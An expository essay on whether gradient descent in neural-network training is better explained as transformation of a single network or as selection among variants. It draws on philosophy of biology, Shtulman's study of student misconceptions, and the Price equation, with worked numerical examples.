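# Is Gradient Descent a Transformation or a Selection Process?

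## What is the transformational model, and why is it wrong about evolution?

Gradient descent is the procedure that trains modern neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other current AI systems. What a network computes depends on its parameters, a very long list of adjustable numbers. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all of them a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. Natural selection adapts living things to their surroundings, as inherited traits that help them reproduce become more common over the generations.

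Evolution and gradient descent both produce intricate, well-fitted things without anyone working out the details, and people who write about AI often describe training in evolutionary terms. They say that training "selects for" a behaviour or "favours" one sort of network over another. Whether these terms fit depends on what kind of explanation each process needs, and biologists and philosophers of biology already have a distinction for answering that question.

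### Two ways for a group to change

When a group's average shifts, either its members have changed or some have joined or left. A town's average age rises when its residents get older or when young people move out.

Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, an essay Lewontin first published alone, call a theory transformational if it explains change in a system by a change that every element undergoes. Their example from modern science is the stars. Each star follows the same life history, from main sequence to red giant to white dwarf, so the history of the ensemble is the history of every star in it. They read Lamarck's theory of evolution the same way. In that theory, giraffes' necks grew longer over time because each giraffe stretched towards the treetops and passed its longer neck on to its young.

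Darwin's theory, which they call variational, has a different structure. The members of a population differ from one another, some types persist while others disappear, and the population changes even if no member does. Godfrey-Smith sets out the simplest model of this in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of a textbook on the philosophy of biology. If p is the share of dark moths in a population, a and b are the average numbers of offspring that dark and pale moths leave, and every offspring has its parent's colour, then the dark share in the next generation is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). If one moth in ten starts out dark, and dark moths leave twice as many offspring as pale ones, the dark share is 18% after one generation and 99% after ten, though no moth has changed colour.

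A variational explanation accounts for a change in a group by a change in its mix of variants. A transformational explanation accounts for a change in a group by changes in its members, or for a change in a single thing by changes in the thing itself. A single star, for example, can redden and shrink, but it has no mix of types to alter, so a variational explanation doesn't apply to it unless it has parts that vary and compete.

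Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, illustrated the contrast in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a classroom in which every child reads at third-grade level. We could explain this child by child, for example by saying that one had a patient teacher and another learned from an older sister. We could also explain it by saying that the school admits only children who already read at that level.

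Sober drew a stronger conclusion from the example. The admissions rule explains why everybody in the room can read, but not why Sam, one of the pupils, can, because Sam could read before he got to the door. *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson, 2013) states the general claim that natural selection cannot explain why a given organism has its traits, as opposed to that same organism having different ones.

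Philosophers have argued about this ever since. Karen Neander objected that selection, repeated over many generations, builds complex traits that would otherwise not exist, and so helps to explain why anyone has them. Denis Walsh replied that she had explained why there are any organisms with the trait, whereas Sober had asked about an organism whose existence is already given. Cheng (2025), in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, rejects the existing criticisms of Sober but offers three kinds of case in which Sober's claim fails. An animal may owe a trait to the strain of microbe living inside it, and selection among microbes may have determined which strain was available to move in. A bacterium may owe a trait to a gene from another species, where selection had preserved the gene. A male mouse might father only daughters because a gene on his X chromosome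 blocks the development of sperm that lack it, which is selection among genes. In these cases, selection acts on one set of things and the trait appears in another. Where parents simply pass genes to offspring within one population, Sober's point looks sound, and Cheng grants that it holds in many cases.

### What natural selection requires

Lewontin also supplied the usual statement of when evolution by natural selection occurs, which Godfrey-Smith quotes and then picks at. It has three conditions:

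1. The members of a species vary in their traits.
2. The variation is partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
3. Different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

The same conditions apply when the trait is a complex behaviour. The biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that human xenophobia evolved by selection. Sober explains in *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory* that this claim implies that members of an ancestral population differed in how xenophobic they were, that the more xenophobic were fitter, and that children inherited the trait.

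The conditions do not quite guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith, adapting a case from Robert Brandon, imagines two large and two small individuals that reproduce without sex. The large ones leave more offspring, but one large parent has a small child, and the next generation again contains two of each. There was variation, there was some heredity, there were differences in reproduction, and the population stayed where it was. (The Price equation, an identity that splits a population's change into a selection term and a transmission term, keeps the accounts in cases like this.)

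The conditions for selection don't require genes, a battle for life, or randomness. Selection could still operate if new variants tended towards useful traits, but in living things they don't. *Understanding Natural Selection* (Gregory, 2009) describes a two-step process. First, chance errors in copying DNA produce new variants, and an error is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Then the variants reproduce at unequal rates that depend partly on how useful they are.

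### The model many people hold instead

The transformational model is the common mistaken view of evolution in which a species adapts because its members, or some essence they share, change to fit the environment. In *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution* (2006), the psychologist Andrew Shtulman tested whether students hold this view as a coherent theory or just make scattered errors. He gave 30 questions to 42 Harvard Summer School students, 29 of them still in high school, and to three biologists with doctorates as a check on the test itself. There were five questions on each of six phenomena: variation, inheritance, adaptation, domestication, speciation and extinction. A variational answer scored +1, a transformational answer −1 and an ambiguous one 0. Shtulman told everyone to answer according to Darwin's theory whether or not they believed it, so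 the test measured understanding rather than belief.

One task used England's peppered moths, which became darker on average during the nineteenth century as soot covered the countryside. Respondents saw five rows of five moth outlines, one row for every 25 years from 1800 to 1900, and shaded each row as the random sample they would expect to catch. People who think of an adaptation spreading draw a few dark moths early on and more in each later row, while people who think of the whole species transforming draw uniform rows, each a little darker than the last. Of the respondents, 22% drew the variational pattern, 47% drew the transformational one, and 31% drew something ambiguous. These percentages give whole numbers of people only if the total is 45, which includes the three biologists. The biologists all scored at least 28 out of 30 on the whole test, so they must be among the 22%, which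 means seven of the 42 students drew the variational pattern.

The strict scoring rule counted a pair of rows as variational only if the darkest moth in the later row was no darker than the darkest in the earlier one. A respondent who imagined a new mutation producing a darker moth in 1850 therefore lost a point for that pair. But losing one point out of four would not have turned a variational result into a transformational one.

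In another question, respondents chose which explanation of a youth basketball team's improvement since last season was most like Darwin's explanation of adaptation. The choices were that the returning players grew over the summer, that anyone who plays a sport for more than one season improves at it, that the players practised harder, and that more people tried out for the same number of places. Only the last explanation involves a change in who is on the team, and 49% of respondents chose it. Another 22% chose growth, 16% chose improvement through playing and 13% chose harder practice. (Shtulman's appendix lists 23 of the 45 respondents as answering correctly, one more than 49% implies.) A companion question closely resembled Sober's classroom example. The average test score at a private school rises, and the Darwinian explanation is that the school no longer applies lower admission standards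 to the children of former pupils. According to the appendix, 22 of the 45 chose it.

Shtulman then ran a cluster analysis, a method that groups people whose answers resemble one another, over all 30 questions. He had expected two groups but found three. Eleven respondents, including the three biologists, were variationists, and 19 were transformationists. He called the remaining 15 pre-variationists. They mostly accepted that offspring inherit their parents' traits, useful or not, and that differential survival matters to adaptation. Eleven pre-variationists chose the selection answer on at least three of the five questions like the basketball one, and no transformationist chose it more than once. But the pre-variationists did as badly as the transformationists on the questions about variation within a species. Shtulman thinks they had added two slogans, "survival of the fittest" and "acquired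 traits are not inherited", to an otherwise transformational view of evolution.

Forty-two students from one summer school and three biologists can't show how common each view is in the general population. But their answers suggest that they were reasoning from a theory and not guessing question by question, because a single factor accounted for 65% of the variance in scores across the six topics. Accepting Darwin's theory did little to prevent the misunderstanding, since 12 of the 19 transformationists endorsed it.

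Shtulman uses "transformational" more broadly than Levins and Lewontin do. Their use covers theories in which change unfolds from within, through fixed stages, and the outside world only starts or interrupts the process, such as Freud's and Piaget's accounts of the mind. Shtulman's students thought the environment required the change, and their view counts as transformational only because the members of a species, or their shared essence, do the changing. The broader sense is the relevant one for neural networks, because the pressure to change comes from the data and the loss.

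### Five marks of the model

The pre-variationists had given up some parts of the transformational model and kept others, so the parts must be separable. There are five:

1. The thing itself changes.
2. Variation among individuals plays no part.
3. Change arises in the direction that is needed.
4. Acquired change passes to the next generation.
5. Differential survival does no work.

Most of these come from the contrasts Shtulman used to build his test, but neither he nor Lewontin gives the list in this form. All five are wrong about evolution, though not all for the same kind of reason.

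The transformational model's claim that the thing itself changes has the most truth in it, because organisms do change throughout their lives. Levins and Lewontin describe fruit flies that grow about 1,100 light-receptor cells in the eye at 15°C and only 750 at 30°C. A run of hot weather would therefore lower the population's average number of these cells by altering each fly, which is a transformational change. But this is a change in how flies develop, and flies of the same genetic type would grow the larger eyes again when the weather cooled. A species adapts over many generations through changes in which inherited variants the population contains, and such a change can go to completion, as with the moths, without any individual changing.

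The transformational model neglects variation because it assumes each species has an essence, or type. If evolution is a change in that type, then differences between individuals are just noise around it. But selection can't act without those differences. If every moth were the same shade of grey, which ones the birds ate would not affect the colour of the next generation.

The idea that change arises in the needed direction is the one people express most readily. Kelemen (2012) calls explanations like "Giraffes have long necks so that they can reach high food" function-based, and their fault is that they treat an effect of the trait as its cause. Explanations from need, such as that the necks grew because the giraffes had to reach higher, at least refer to something that came earlier. Shtulman's transformationists used phrases such as "need to", "have to" and "in order to" three times as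 often as the variationists did. He also told respondents about woodpeckers with one-inch beaks whose only food lives an inch and a half under the bark. More than a third expected any two of them to have longer-beaked chicks, since the birds needed longer beaks to survive. But birds don't get longer beaks because they need them. Mutations have causes, and biologists call them random only because neither the organism nor its surroundings influence which kind of variant turns up.

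This failure differs from the neglect of variation because selection requires variation but does not require undirected mutation. Mutation happens to be undirected in organisms, but as Godfrey-Smith points out, a population whose new variants tended towards useful traits could still evolve by natural selection. So finding that change in some process is directed does not by itself rule out selection there.

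Offspring do not inherit acquired changes because they develop from copied DNA, and stretching a neck or exercising a muscle does not change the DNA sequence. Respondents did comparatively well on this point. When Shtulman asked about the chicks of woodpeckers whose wing feathers biologists had clipped, 29 of the 45 gave a variational answer. The number fell to 22 when the parents had built up strong wing muscles by flying in wind, perhaps because strong muscles, unlike clipped feathers, are useful. Bacteria are a partial exception. A bacterium that takes up a gene from a neighbour, as in Cheng's example, can pass copies to its descendants, but it did not acquire the gene by striving for it.

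The last mistake concerns differential survival. People who hold the transformational model know that many animals die young, but they think this has no bearing on how the species adapts, because all its members share the same changing essence. In Darwin's theory, unequal reproduction is instead what changes the population. A subtler version of the mistake is to think that selection only removes the unfit. The botanist Hugo de Vries called selection "only a sieve" that acts after the real step has been taken. Godfrey-Smith replies with an example. Suppose that a genetic background, X, needs one more mutation to complete an eye. While X is rare, the mutation will almost never occur in an animal that has X. Once selection has made X common, thousands of animals have it, and the mutation would complete the eye in any of them. By making successful variants more common, selection changes what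 mutation can produce next.

### The same five marks in training

Transformational explanation is still the right kind for stars, and people have to look at the mechanism of a process to find out which kind fits it. Immunologists once supposed that the body learns to recognize a new virus by taking an impression of it, like a stamp in wax. Niels Jerne in 1955 and Macfarlane Burnet in 1958 proposed instead that the body makes many different antibodies more or less at random, and that the cells whose antibodies happen to fit the invader then multiply. Their basic idea has held up, and a variational account replaced the transformational one. Godfrey-Smith thinks the variational account goes too far when applied to human thought. The brain evolved by selection, but it can reason and plan its way to a better idea without trying every alternative.

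At first sight, gradient descent looks like a transformational process. Each step of an ordinary training run alters the parameters of a single network, in a direction that the loss and the data set towards improvement. Each step starts from the parameters the last one left, so the network keeps what it has acquired until further training alters it. Variation among rival networks doesn't seem to be involved, and the loss can go down without any network being eliminated or copied less than others.

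If that description is right, the five claims that are false of evolution are all roughly true of training. This is an inference from the definitions, since Lewontin, Sober and Shtulman were writing about organisms. The student who thinks the basketball team won because its players practised harder would be wrong about evolution but roughly right about how a neural network learns.

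## What does a gradient step change, and does it fit the model?

A network with one parameter is enough to show what a step of gradient descent does. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight, w, and outputs the result. The training data contain one example, with input 2 and correct output 6, so w should be 3. If w starts at 1, the network outputs 2, which is 4 too low. The squared error, a common loss for numerical outputs, is 16.

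The training program uses the gradient to set which way to move w. The gradient is a list with one slope for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased. Here the loss is (2w − 6)² and its slope is 4(2w − 6), which is −16 when w is 1. The minus sign means that a small increase in w lowers the loss.

The update rule is

θ′ = θ − η∇L

where θ stands for all the parameters before the step, θ′ for the parameters after it, and ∇L for the gradient of the loss. The learning rate, η, is a small positive number that developers choose, and it scales the step. With η = 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The network now outputs 3.6, and the loss has fallen to 5.76.

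The slope at w = 1.8 is −9.6, so the next step moves w to 2.28 and the loss falls to about 2.07. A third step takes w to about 2.57 and the loss to 0.75. The steps get shorter although η stays the same, because the slope flattens as w approaches 3.

The same rule applies with more parameters. They all move at once, each in proportion to its own slope. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the function 0.1x₁² + 2x₂² as a stand-in for a loss with two parameters. If x₁ starts at −5 and x₂ at −2, their slopes are −1 and −8, so the first step moves x₂ eight times as far as x₁.

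Real training sets are too big for a program to compute the exact gradient at every step. Programs estimate it from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the examples, which is why people call the procedure stochastic gradient descent. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* gives the example of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Training it on 1.28 million images in mini-batches of 256 takes 450,000 steps, and using all the images at each step would take 5,000 times as much computation. The estimate equals the exact gradient on average, and its variance halves when the mini-batch doubles in size. But any one estimate can be wrong, so with a constant learning rate the parameters end up fluctuating around good values.

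### One network before, one network after

In the worked example there was one network before the step and one after it. The program overwrote a number in the network with w = 1. There were no other networks to compare it with, and the program didn't discard it for a better one.

In a group of thirty networks of the same kind, each with a fixed weight, twenty have w = 0 and ten have w = 3, so the average weight is 1. If somebody deletes eight networks with w = 0 and adds eight copies of networks with w = 3, the average rises to 1.8, just as the weight did in the training step. But no network in the group ever had a weight of 1 or 1.8, and none improved. The change in the average therefore needs a variational explanation, unlike the training step, which needs a transformational one.

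A slope describes how the loss would change if w were slightly different, but training programs normally find it without trying those alternatives. They use backpropagation, which calculates all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, without running any altered networks. A program could instead estimate the slope by comparing alternatives. At w = 1.01 the loss is about 15.84, a drop of 0.16 for a change of 0.01, which puts the slope at about −16. A program that did this for each parameter would be trying out variants and discarding them.

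### The five marks

The table lists a verdict on each of the transformational model's five claims for a single training run on a fixed set of examples.

| Claim | Verdict for one training run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The thing itself changes | Holds | Each step overwrites the network's own parameters |
| Variation among individuals plays no part | Holds | There is only one network |
| Change arises in the direction that is needed | Holds in part | The step heads towards lower loss on the sampled data, which may not be what anyone needs |
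| Acquired change passes to the next generation | Holds, with "next state" in place of "next generation" | Each step starts from the altered parameters |
| Differential survival does no work | Holds | Nothing dies out or gets copied less than its rivals |

Gradient descent changes only the network's parameters and leaves its architecture (the number of units and how they connect) the same. This still changes the network itself, because the parameters determine what it computes.

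Training involves variation, but not among competing networks, as selection would require. The examples in a mini-batch differ from one another, and the network usually starts from random parameters that would differ in another run. Identical moths could not have adapted by selection, whereas our network improved by learning from a single example, with no other network to differ from.

The second training step begins with the weight of 1.8 that the first step produced, whereas a woodpecker's chicks don't inherit the wing muscles their parent built up. The run is a lineage in that each state arises from the one before it, but "generation" is a loose word for these states because they succeed one another within a single network. Acquired changes are also literally inherited when a developer copies a trained network, because the copy has all the acquired parameters.

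The last verdict applies only within a single training run. Developers sometimes train several networks and keep the best, which is selection among runs. Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the network makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the attempts do compete.

### Direction without need

The program computed the slope at w = 1 from its one example, multiplied it by 0.05 and subtracted the result from w. The loss and the data determined the direction of the change. The program never used the number 3, so a need to reach 3 doesn't explain why w went up.

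The difference matters when the data are bad. Suppose the mini-batch contains a mislabelled example with input 2 and stated output 1. With w at 1 the network outputs 2, which is now too high, and the slope is +4. The step lowers w from 1 to 0.8. The loss on the mislabelled example falls, but the loss on the correct example rises from 16 to 19.36, so the step improves the fit to the sample and makes the network worse at the task. Even with perfect labels, the loss measures performance on training examples, while people usually want good performance on examples the network hasn't seen.

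The step also involves no foresight, because a slope describes the function only near the current parameters. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a one-parameter function, x cos(0.15πx), with a local minimum of about −1.2 near x = −1.8 and a much lower one of about −7.0 near x = 7.3. Gradient descent that starts from 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 goes to the higher minimum, because the function decreases in that direction from 0 and would have to increase before reaching the lower one.

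Old theories of directed evolution had trouble explaining where the direction came from. *Without Miracles*, a book on how people have explained the fit between things and their surroundings, objects to one of these theories because it relied on "smart" processes without explaining what made them smart. Darwin's theory needed no such processes. In training, we know where the direction comes from, because it is calculated from the loss, the data and the current parameters. But people chose the loss and the data, so much of whatever is smart about the process came from them.

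### Blind or directed, one thing or many

As Godfrey-Smith argued in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, directed change doesn't by itself rule out selection. If moths in sooty areas tended to have darker young, birds could still eat the paler ones, and both effects would darken the population.

Selection routinely acts on biased variation in living things. Some changes to DNA happen more often than others for chemical reasons. For example, transitions, which swap one letter for a chemically similar one, are more common than they would be if mutation were unbiased. *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* (2018) describes a set of natural cases in which separate lineages evolved the same adaptation, with 231 events along 55 paths. The changes that mutation favours appeared two to three times as often as expected without the bias. Selection spread these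 changes, but mutation affected which ones were available to spread.

But this bias doesn't favour what is useful. If it did, selection would explain less of the result, as *Toward an Evolutionary-Predictive Foundation for Creativity* (2016) argues about human ideas. People don't produce ideas at random and then discard the bad ones, and the better their first attempts anticipate what will succeed, the less selection explains. In the extreme case, where the variation matches exactly what selection would have favoured, the variation phase "has already done the work".

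Gradient descent comes close to that extreme. If we made a hundred copies of the network with w = 1 and gave each the same training step, all of them would reach 1.8. Deleting half of them would then leave the average unchanged. So even in a population, selection could explain nothing, because the step had left no differences to select on.

Whether change is blind or directed is therefore a separate question from whether it happens to one thing or to many. Natural selection on moths is blind and involves many. Biologists who engineer mutations they expect to help, then keep the best of the batch, have many variants and some direction. A single thing can also change blindly. Answering CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023) on the forum LessWrong, one user suggests the movement of *E. coli* as the best biological parallel for gradient descent. The bacterium swims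 fairly straight when there are more attractants and fewer repellents around it, and otherwise tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. It finds food by trial and error, without needing any other bacterium. Gradient descent on a single network is the remaining combination, directed change to one thing. However, *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows that the average of many independent runs of blind, random mutation is essentially the network that gradient descent produces.

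Most accounts of selection, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, require variation in a population. Arthur (2026) disagrees in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, and he applies his view to neural networks. He says that a system can undergo cumulative selection without a population if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the recent ones did. His main illustration is a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters that must spell a phrase from *Hamlet*. Guessing all the letters afresh once a second would take about 10²⁵ years on average, but if each wheel stays put once it is right, the job takes about ten minutes. Although there is only one lock, Arthur thinks we can still say that the process selects the phrase, just as a diner with one menu can select a dish.

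In Arthur's account of training, the random mini-batches supply the variation. Parameters with a high loss have steep slopes and soon change, while parameters near the optimum barely move and so persist. A small learning rate keeps each state close to the last. Arthur admits that the gradient biases the variation, but he sees little harm in counting training as cumulative selection and compares it to selective breeding.

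The comparison with breeding is weak because a breeder chooses among animals. On the lock, too, wrong letters come up and are later replaced. Our training step produced only one candidate, 1.8. The randomness in training is error in the gradient estimate, and it isn't what lowers the loss. Gradient descent on the full data has no such error and still works, as it did in the worked example.

Arthur's link between persistence and quality also fails in some cases. Dive into Deep Learning minimizes tanh x, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, starting from x = 4. The value there is close to the maximum, but the slope is only 0.0013, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 takes 370 steps to move from 4 to 2. This state persists because the curve is flat, even though it is nearly the worst state available.

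This dispute is partly over the word "selection". Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree, which depends on whether a process's new variation is undirected, whether small improvements can accumulate, and whether successful variants spread by reproducing. Trial-and-error learning accumulates improvements without reproduction, because a successful behaviour doesn't make more behaviours. The brain has to register that it worked and produce something similar later. Gradient descent also accumulates small improvements without reproduction, but its variation is directed, so it is less Darwinian than trial-and-error learning. Even if we grant Arthur the word "selection", the explanation of his lock is still transformational, because the lock that ends up showing the phrase is the one that started without it.

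### Where the transformational model still misleads

Applying the whole transformational model to neural networks would lead to other mistakes. Nothing in the update rule corresponds to a species' shared essence. The parameters and architecture together determine what the network computes, and the step changes the parameters directly. People who hold the model also tend to treat the average as the true type, which can be badly wrong for networks. If a layer has eight hidden units (the intermediate components between input and output), we can put them in any of 40,320 orders, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Each order gives a different list of parameters. Averaging all the lists makes every unit identical, and Dive into Deep Learning points out that the resulting network behaves like one with a single unit and has a higher loss.

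A gradient step doesn't involve effort either. Its size depends on the slope and the learning rate, and the training program applies it from outside the network. A network on a plateau, like the one in the tanh example, moves slowly however high its loss is. The basketball players who practised harder are therefore a poor analogy for training in this respect. The answer that anyone improves by playing for more than one season is closer, because the improvement comes from the process rather than from anyone's resolve.

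Shtulman expected people who hold the transformational model to underestimate extinction, since on their view a species can always adapt. A gradient step, however, can increase the loss even when the data are perfect. If the learning rate in our example had been 0.3, the first step would have moved w from 1 to 5.8, far past 3, and raised the loss from 16 to 31.36. The next step would have overshot in the other direction and roughly doubled the loss again.

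Dive into Deep Learning shows that, near a low point, gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is less than 2 divided by the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. The curvature in our example is 8, so any rate above 0.25 drives w away from 3. In a network with many parameters, the direction with the largest curvature sets the limit, and that curvature changes during training. The textbook describes a 2021 finding by Cohen and colleagues that when training uses the full data at each step, the largest curvature rises as the loss falls, until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate. It then stays near that value, and the loss rises on some steps but keeps falling over the long run.

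## Can selection and gradient descent be written as the same process?

A group of networks can reach the same average weight as a single trained network without any member improving, as the group of thirty did. The Price equation distinguishes these cases by separating change from variants becoming more or less common from change in the variants themselves. Several recent arguments that natural selection and gradient descent share one mathematical form start from this equation, which George Price published in 1970.

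### The Price equation

Suppose a population contains several variants. Variant i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has the value θᵢ, which could be a moth's darkness or a network's weight. After one round of reproduction or training, its share is qᵢ′ and its value is θᵢ′. The average was Σqᵢθᵢ and is now Σqᵢ′θᵢ′, where Σ means adding up over all the variants. If we subtract the old average from the new one, and add and subtract Σqᵢ′θᵢ along the way, we get

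Δθ̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)θᵢ + Σqᵢ′(θᵢ′ − θᵢ)

where Δ stands for a change and the bar for an average. The sum with (qᵢ′ − qᵢ) holds the values fixed and lets the shares change. The sum with (θᵢ′ − θᵢ) holds the shares at their new level and lets the values change.

The relative fitness of a variant, wᵢ, is the factor by which its share grows, qᵢ′/qᵢ. (The letter w stood for a network's weight earlier. From here on the weight is θ.) The shares add up to 1 before and after, so the average of w is 1. The sum over changing shares is then the covariance of w and θ, a measure of how far high values of one go with high values of the other. The sum over changing values is the average of w times the change in θ. The Price equation is therefore

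Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

where E means the average over the original population. Cov(w, θ) is the selection term and E(wΔθ) is the transmission term. In biology, as *Price's equation made clear* explains, the transmission term matters when offspring differ systematically from their parents.

For example, a population might have three variants in equal shares, with θ = 1, 2 and 3 and relative fitness 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Selection changes their shares from a third each to a sixth, a third and a half, which raises the average θ from 2 to 2.33. No variant's θ changes, so the transmission term is zero. The covariance between relative fitness and θ is ((−0.5)(−1) + (0)(0) + (0.5)(1)) / 3, or 0.33, which is the whole change.

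For a single network with θ = 2 and the same loss as before, (2θ − 6)², the slope is −8, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 1/24 moves θ to 2.33. The network is the entire population before and after the step, so its relative fitness is 1. With only one variant, the covariance between fitness and θ is zero. The transmission term is 1 × 0.33, which again is the whole change.

So a purely variational change and a purely transformational one moved the average by the same amount. Developers can also combine the two. If each of the three networks takes the gradient step, their weights become 1.67, 2.33 and 3. If the developers then copy and delete networks in the same proportions as before, the average reaches 2.56. The selection term is still 0.33, and the transmission term is 0.22. The transmission term is smaller than the average step of 0.33 because the equation counts each step in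 proportion to the copies its network leaves, and the network that moved furthest left the fewest copies.

The selection and transmission terms can also cancel. This is how Godfrey-Smith's two large and two small individuals could reproduce unequally and still be followed by two large and two small offspring. Let large count as 1 and small as 0. If one large parent leaves two offspring, the other large parent and one small parent leave one each, and the other small parent leaves none, the selection term is +0.25. If the large parent with one child has a small child, and all other offspring match their parents, the transmission term is −0.25.

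The selection and transmission terms do not always match the variational and transformational parts of a change. In biology, Δθ usually compares a parent with its offspring, not an organism with its later self. If every moth had young slightly darker than itself, the population would darken through the transmission term although no moth changed colour. When a program trains a network in place, the earlier and later states belong to the same object, so the transmission term does record a change in the network itself.

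The split also depends on what we count as a member of the population. If parts inside each member compete, the effect counts as a change in that member and so appears in the transmission term. A covariance of zero among networks therefore rules out selection among networks, but not selection among the parts inside a network.

### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning methods are special cases of one law:

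Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. The metric, M, determines how far a given force moves the parameters in each direction. The bias, b, covers changes from other sources, such as momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the current one. The noise, ξ, has a mean of zero.

Frank gets the first part of the law from the selection term. If we plot fitness against θ and fit a straight line with slope f, the covariance equals f times the variance of θ. For the three variants, the slope is 0.5 and the variance is 0.67, so the covariance is 0.33. The variance is therefore the metric. With many parameters, it becomes a covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of parameters varies together. The transmission term gives the bias.

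The average of a population with more variance moves further under the same force. If the three variants had values of 0, 2 and 4, with fitness still rising by 0.5 per unit, the average would move by 1.33, four times as far. If they had values of 1.9, 2 and 2.1, it would move by only 0.003.

This matters for the step from a population to a single network. As the variants move closer to their average, the slope of the fitted line becomes the gradient at that point, and Frank concludes that the law also covers updates to a single list of parameters. But the variance shrinks to zero in the same limit, and a population without variance doesn't respond to selection, however large the force. To keep the parameters moving, Frank has to replace the covariance matrix with something else. For gradient descent, the replacement is the learning rate, which is the same in every direction. In the example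 with one network, the force is 8, positive because performance is the loss with its sign reversed, and the metric is 1/24. Their product is again 0.33.

Frank justifies the substitution by pointing out, correctly, that M, f, b and ξ are enough to work out where the parameters end up, and that knowing the frequencies of different variants would add nothing to that calculation. But we need the frequencies to tell selection from modification. A product of 0.33 could come from 0.5 × 0.67 in a population or from 8 × 1/24 in a network.

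Price's equation puts a gradient step in the transmission term because the single network itself has changed. Frank's law puts the step in the term derived from selection and momentum in the term derived from transmission, although both alter the same network in the same way. Frank writes that updates differ in whether changing frequencies or other features of the system set the metric and the slopes, and he calls the law a notational partition of change.

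He also arranges learning methods on a spectrum from local to population-based, according to where each gets its force and its metric.

| Method | Source of the force | Source of the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Gradient at one point | A fixed learning rate |
| Newton's method | Gradient at one point | Curvature at the same point |
| Natural gradient | Gradient at one point | Curvature averaged over a spread of alternatives |
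| CMA-ES, an evolution strategy | Ranking of sampled candidates | Covariance of the sampling distribution, which the algorithm adapts |
| Natural selection | Regression of fitness on traits | Covariance of traits in the population |

Stochastic gradient descent is harder to classify. Frank calls it a quasi-population method because it averages the gradients from a batch of examples. Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, combines gradients from many past steps, and Frank treats the sequence of past parameters as a population spread over time. But neither the batch nor the sequence is a population of competing networks. The batch is a set of examples, and the past parameters are successive states of one network, none of which left more copies than another.

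CMA-ES does compare candidates. It samples them around a target, ranks them, and moves the target towards the better ones. The new target is still an average, so it will usually match none of the candidates tested.

### What a shared formula shows about mechanism

The Price equation assumes nothing about biology. We derived it by subtracting one average from another and rearranging, so it holds for any group with any history. *Price's equation made clear* argues that this doesn't make the equation useless, but agrees that it is a mathematical identity and doesn't predict what will happen. The fact that a process fits the equation is therefore no evidence that it resembles natural selection.

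In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka argue that even the separate terms of the Price equation have a causal meaning only if we add assumptions about what causes what. Suppose dark moths leave more offspring because the gene that darkens them also protects them from disease, and their colour itself has no effect on fitness. The covariance between colour and fitness would be the same as if birds had eaten the pale moths.

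Frank shows that Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has the same form as a change in frequencies, with the likelihood of the evidence in the role of fitness. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a coin lands heads 25% of the time or 75% of the time, and it lands heads once. The probabilities of the two hypotheses become 25% and 75%. Their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, and the average estimate of the chance of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.625, with the selection term accounting for the whole change. The change is variational in form, since each hypothesis stays the same while its weight changes. But the formula leaves out the fact that no hypothesis reproduced and that one person did all the revising.

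Human culture is a closer parallel to training, because people alter what they pass on. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) uses the Price equation to show how cultural evolution differs from genetic evolution. The well-designed features of cultural traditions may owe more to biases in transmission than to selection among traditions. A recipe could improve because cooks copy the better version more often, or because each cook fixes something before handing it on. The equation can describe both processes, and we have to look at what the cooks did to find out which happened.

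Gradient descent and selection can produce the same total but divide it differently between the terms. So the algebra locates the difference between them, but doesn't show that they are one process.

### Gradient descent from blind mutation

There is a stronger kind of result, which begins with mutation and selection and derives the gradient from them. Suppose an organism splits into an exact clone and a mutant, one of them goes on to become the next parent, and the mutant's chance of winning rises with its advantage in fitness. Under six assumptions, the average mutation that wins points straight up the slope of the fitness function:

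1. Each genome has a fixed fitness score, whatever else is in the population.
2. A genome is a list of numbers whose length never changes.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are infinitesimally small.
5. The population alternates between one parent and its two offspring.
6. Genes never mix between lineages.

The proof relies on symmetry. For a tiny mutation, the change in fitness is the length of the mutation times the steepness of the slope times the cosine of the angle between the mutation and the uphill direction. A mutation's direction therefore affects the mutant's chance of winning only through that angle. Any mutation that leans to one side of uphill has a mirror image that leans equally far to the other side, is equally likely to occur and is equally likely to win. Over many mutations, the sideways parts cancel, and because uphill mutants win more often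 than downhill ones, the average change points along the gradient.

In our network, which has a single weight of 1, a mutation of +0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.16, and one of −0.01 raises it by about as much. If the better mutant beats the clone 51% of the time and the worse one does so 49% of the time, the average winning mutation is +0.0002. Each winning mutation moves the weight by 0.01 in one direction or the other, fifty times as far as the average, so a single lineage mostly wanders and only slowly drifts towards 3.

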